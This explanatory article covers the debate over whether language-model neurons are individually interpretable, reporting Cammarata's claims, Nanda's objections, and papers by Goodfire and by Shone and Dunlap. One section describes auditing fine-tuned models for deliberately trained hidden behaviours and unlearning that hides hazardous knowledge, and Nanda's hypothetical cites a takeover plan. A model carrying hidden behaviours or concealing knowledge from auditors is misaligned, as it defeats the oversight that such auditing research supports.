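The audit tests whether the texts that activate a pole have something in common, and the result depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Including weaker activations adds related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools also make mistakes. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which a tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata advises against taking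 a single score too seriously. In small samples he studied more closely, he judged about 97% of poles free of arbitrary mixtures when he looked only at strong activations.

He attributes the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization, in which neurons start to detect things related to what they already detect as training continues. One neuron first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who sees only the trained neuron might think it responds to unrelated things.

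The best-known example of a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is one in InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which challenges the usual explanation, superposition. Part of the evidence is that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while round shapes have the opposite effect. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

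Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. If limited size forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed more of them. This is probably his best evidence, though it comes from an image classifier that is tiny by current standards.

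### How much has changed since 2023

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable have both changed, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is even less informative because the models also differ. thezvi, a newsletter that reviewed the debate, makes the same point.

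According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings.

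This is a serious problem because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost anything. Sometimes the theme is real. In one frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr" and on strings of encoded characters in web addresses, which decoded to words with "pr". To test how often auditors find themes that aren't real, researchers could mix texts from two randomly chosen neurons, present them as the texts for one neuron, and see how often the auditors still report one main job. If auditors reported one for half of the mixtures, a score of 90% for real neurons would be much less impressive.

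Small models provide some counterexamples. *DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting neurons into more specific parts, examined three neurons in a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. One responded to both web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron scored 0.93 for automatic interpretability, so a high score doesn't rule out a mixture. Cammarata would expect neurons in such a small model to be broad, but web styling and conversation share no obvious broad concept.

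Nanda also objects that descriptions of individual units would be incomplete even if they were all correct. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. An auditor who had correctly labelled both would still miss the plan. The same objection applies to shapes, since a list of correctly named shapes doesn't show what the model does when several are active together.

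### The technical paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the preliminary audit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLPs.

The first test of whether weak activations matter removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If this holds up, auditors can concentrate on strong activations without ignoring most of what the model does on ordinary text. However, a small change in average loss doesn't rule out large changes in rare behaviour.

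To decide how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which other neurons drive it and which use its output. They grouped similar patterns of connections into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better test than whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated meanings.

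AI agents then ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, and the figure would mean less in an audit. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, fewer than 2% of the passages the judge flags would activate the neuron.

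They also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with values that a model predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, the predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The agents could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. Together, these tests are harder than those most labels for shapes have passed.

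The paper lists "directions and manifolds in activation space" among the units that might have been necessary if single neurons had turned out to lack identifiable roles. But its main results don't compare neurons with shapes on any practical task, so the paper doesn't show which is more useful.

### Using neurons to audit a model

Some evidence comes from outside Goodfire. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied neurons at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so they are not completely independent of it.

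Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases it adds "John". They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The same neuron can still add different concepts on different occasions, so this result doesn't show that each neuron adds only one concept.

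*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) uses neurons for practical tasks in open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. These are good results, since choosing neurons takes no labels or extra training.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons in audits. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in. They then examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden.

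None of the studies of shapes includes a comparable audit. Shapes could help more than neurons if fine-tuning changed a whole range of values at once, such as how confident a model sounds, because an auditor might see one shift instead of many small changes to neurons. To test this, someone could train a hidden behaviour of that kind into several models, then give one group of auditors the neurons and another the shapes, with the same amount of time for each. A third group should have only ordinary prompts, since an auditor may find the behaviour by asking the right questions.

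### Readable neurons can draw a circle

A model can have both readable neurons and curved shapes, because they are found in different parts of it. The neurons are inside the MLPs, and the shapes are mostly in the residual stream, where the neurons' outputs are added.

Suppose 12 neurons each respond most strongly to one month. Neuron $i$ has the angle $\varphi_i$, with 30 degrees between neighbours, and writes in the direction $d_i=(\cos\varphi_i,\sin\varphi_i)$. When the month is at angle $\varphi$, the neuron's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\varphi-\varphi_i))$. Their outputs then add up to

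$$\sum_{i=1}^{12}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\varphi-\varphi_i)\big)\,d_i=3\,(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi),$$

which is a perfect circle of radius 3. Each neuron has a simple description, such as "around March", and the residual stream contains a ring. But the 12 descriptions don't mention the ring, just as labels for SAE features can miss the shape they share. Someone still has to discover that these neurons belong together.

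Feucht and colleagues found a similar real example in Llama 3.1 8B, a set of 28 neurons used for addition. Identifying these neurons shows which parts of the model do the addition. The neurons write their outputs to circles, which explain why the outputs add up to the right answer.

Readable neurons don't remove superposition from the residual stream either. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and all 458,752 write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has only one function. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Nanda's explanation of the reverse case, where neurons look mixed only because the meaningful directions don't line up with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that mixed neurons don't prove superposition. Cammarata may therefore be right about the cat and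 car neuron, but that wouldn't tell us much about the amount of superposition in the residual stream.

The two views do disagree about where to start. Cammarata wants researchers to study the network's own neurons and connections before they train a second model to decompose it. That avoids training SAEs but leaves nearly as much to name, since Llama's neurons have about 917,000 poles and SAEs with 32,768 features per layer would produce about a million features.

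Grouping is likely to be necessary with both shapes and simpler units, and it may be easier to check with neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups automatically by running ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and linking neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing the group changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (zero would mean no change). Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are always active, gave a divergence of 0.053.

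Bhalla and colleagues searched the same model for shapes, so researchers could compare the results of the two searches. For each group of neurons up to layer 19, they could measure how much of the space spanned by its write directions overlaps with each shape. If a group writes along the shape for scientific uncertainty, switching off that group should change how the model expresses uncertainty.
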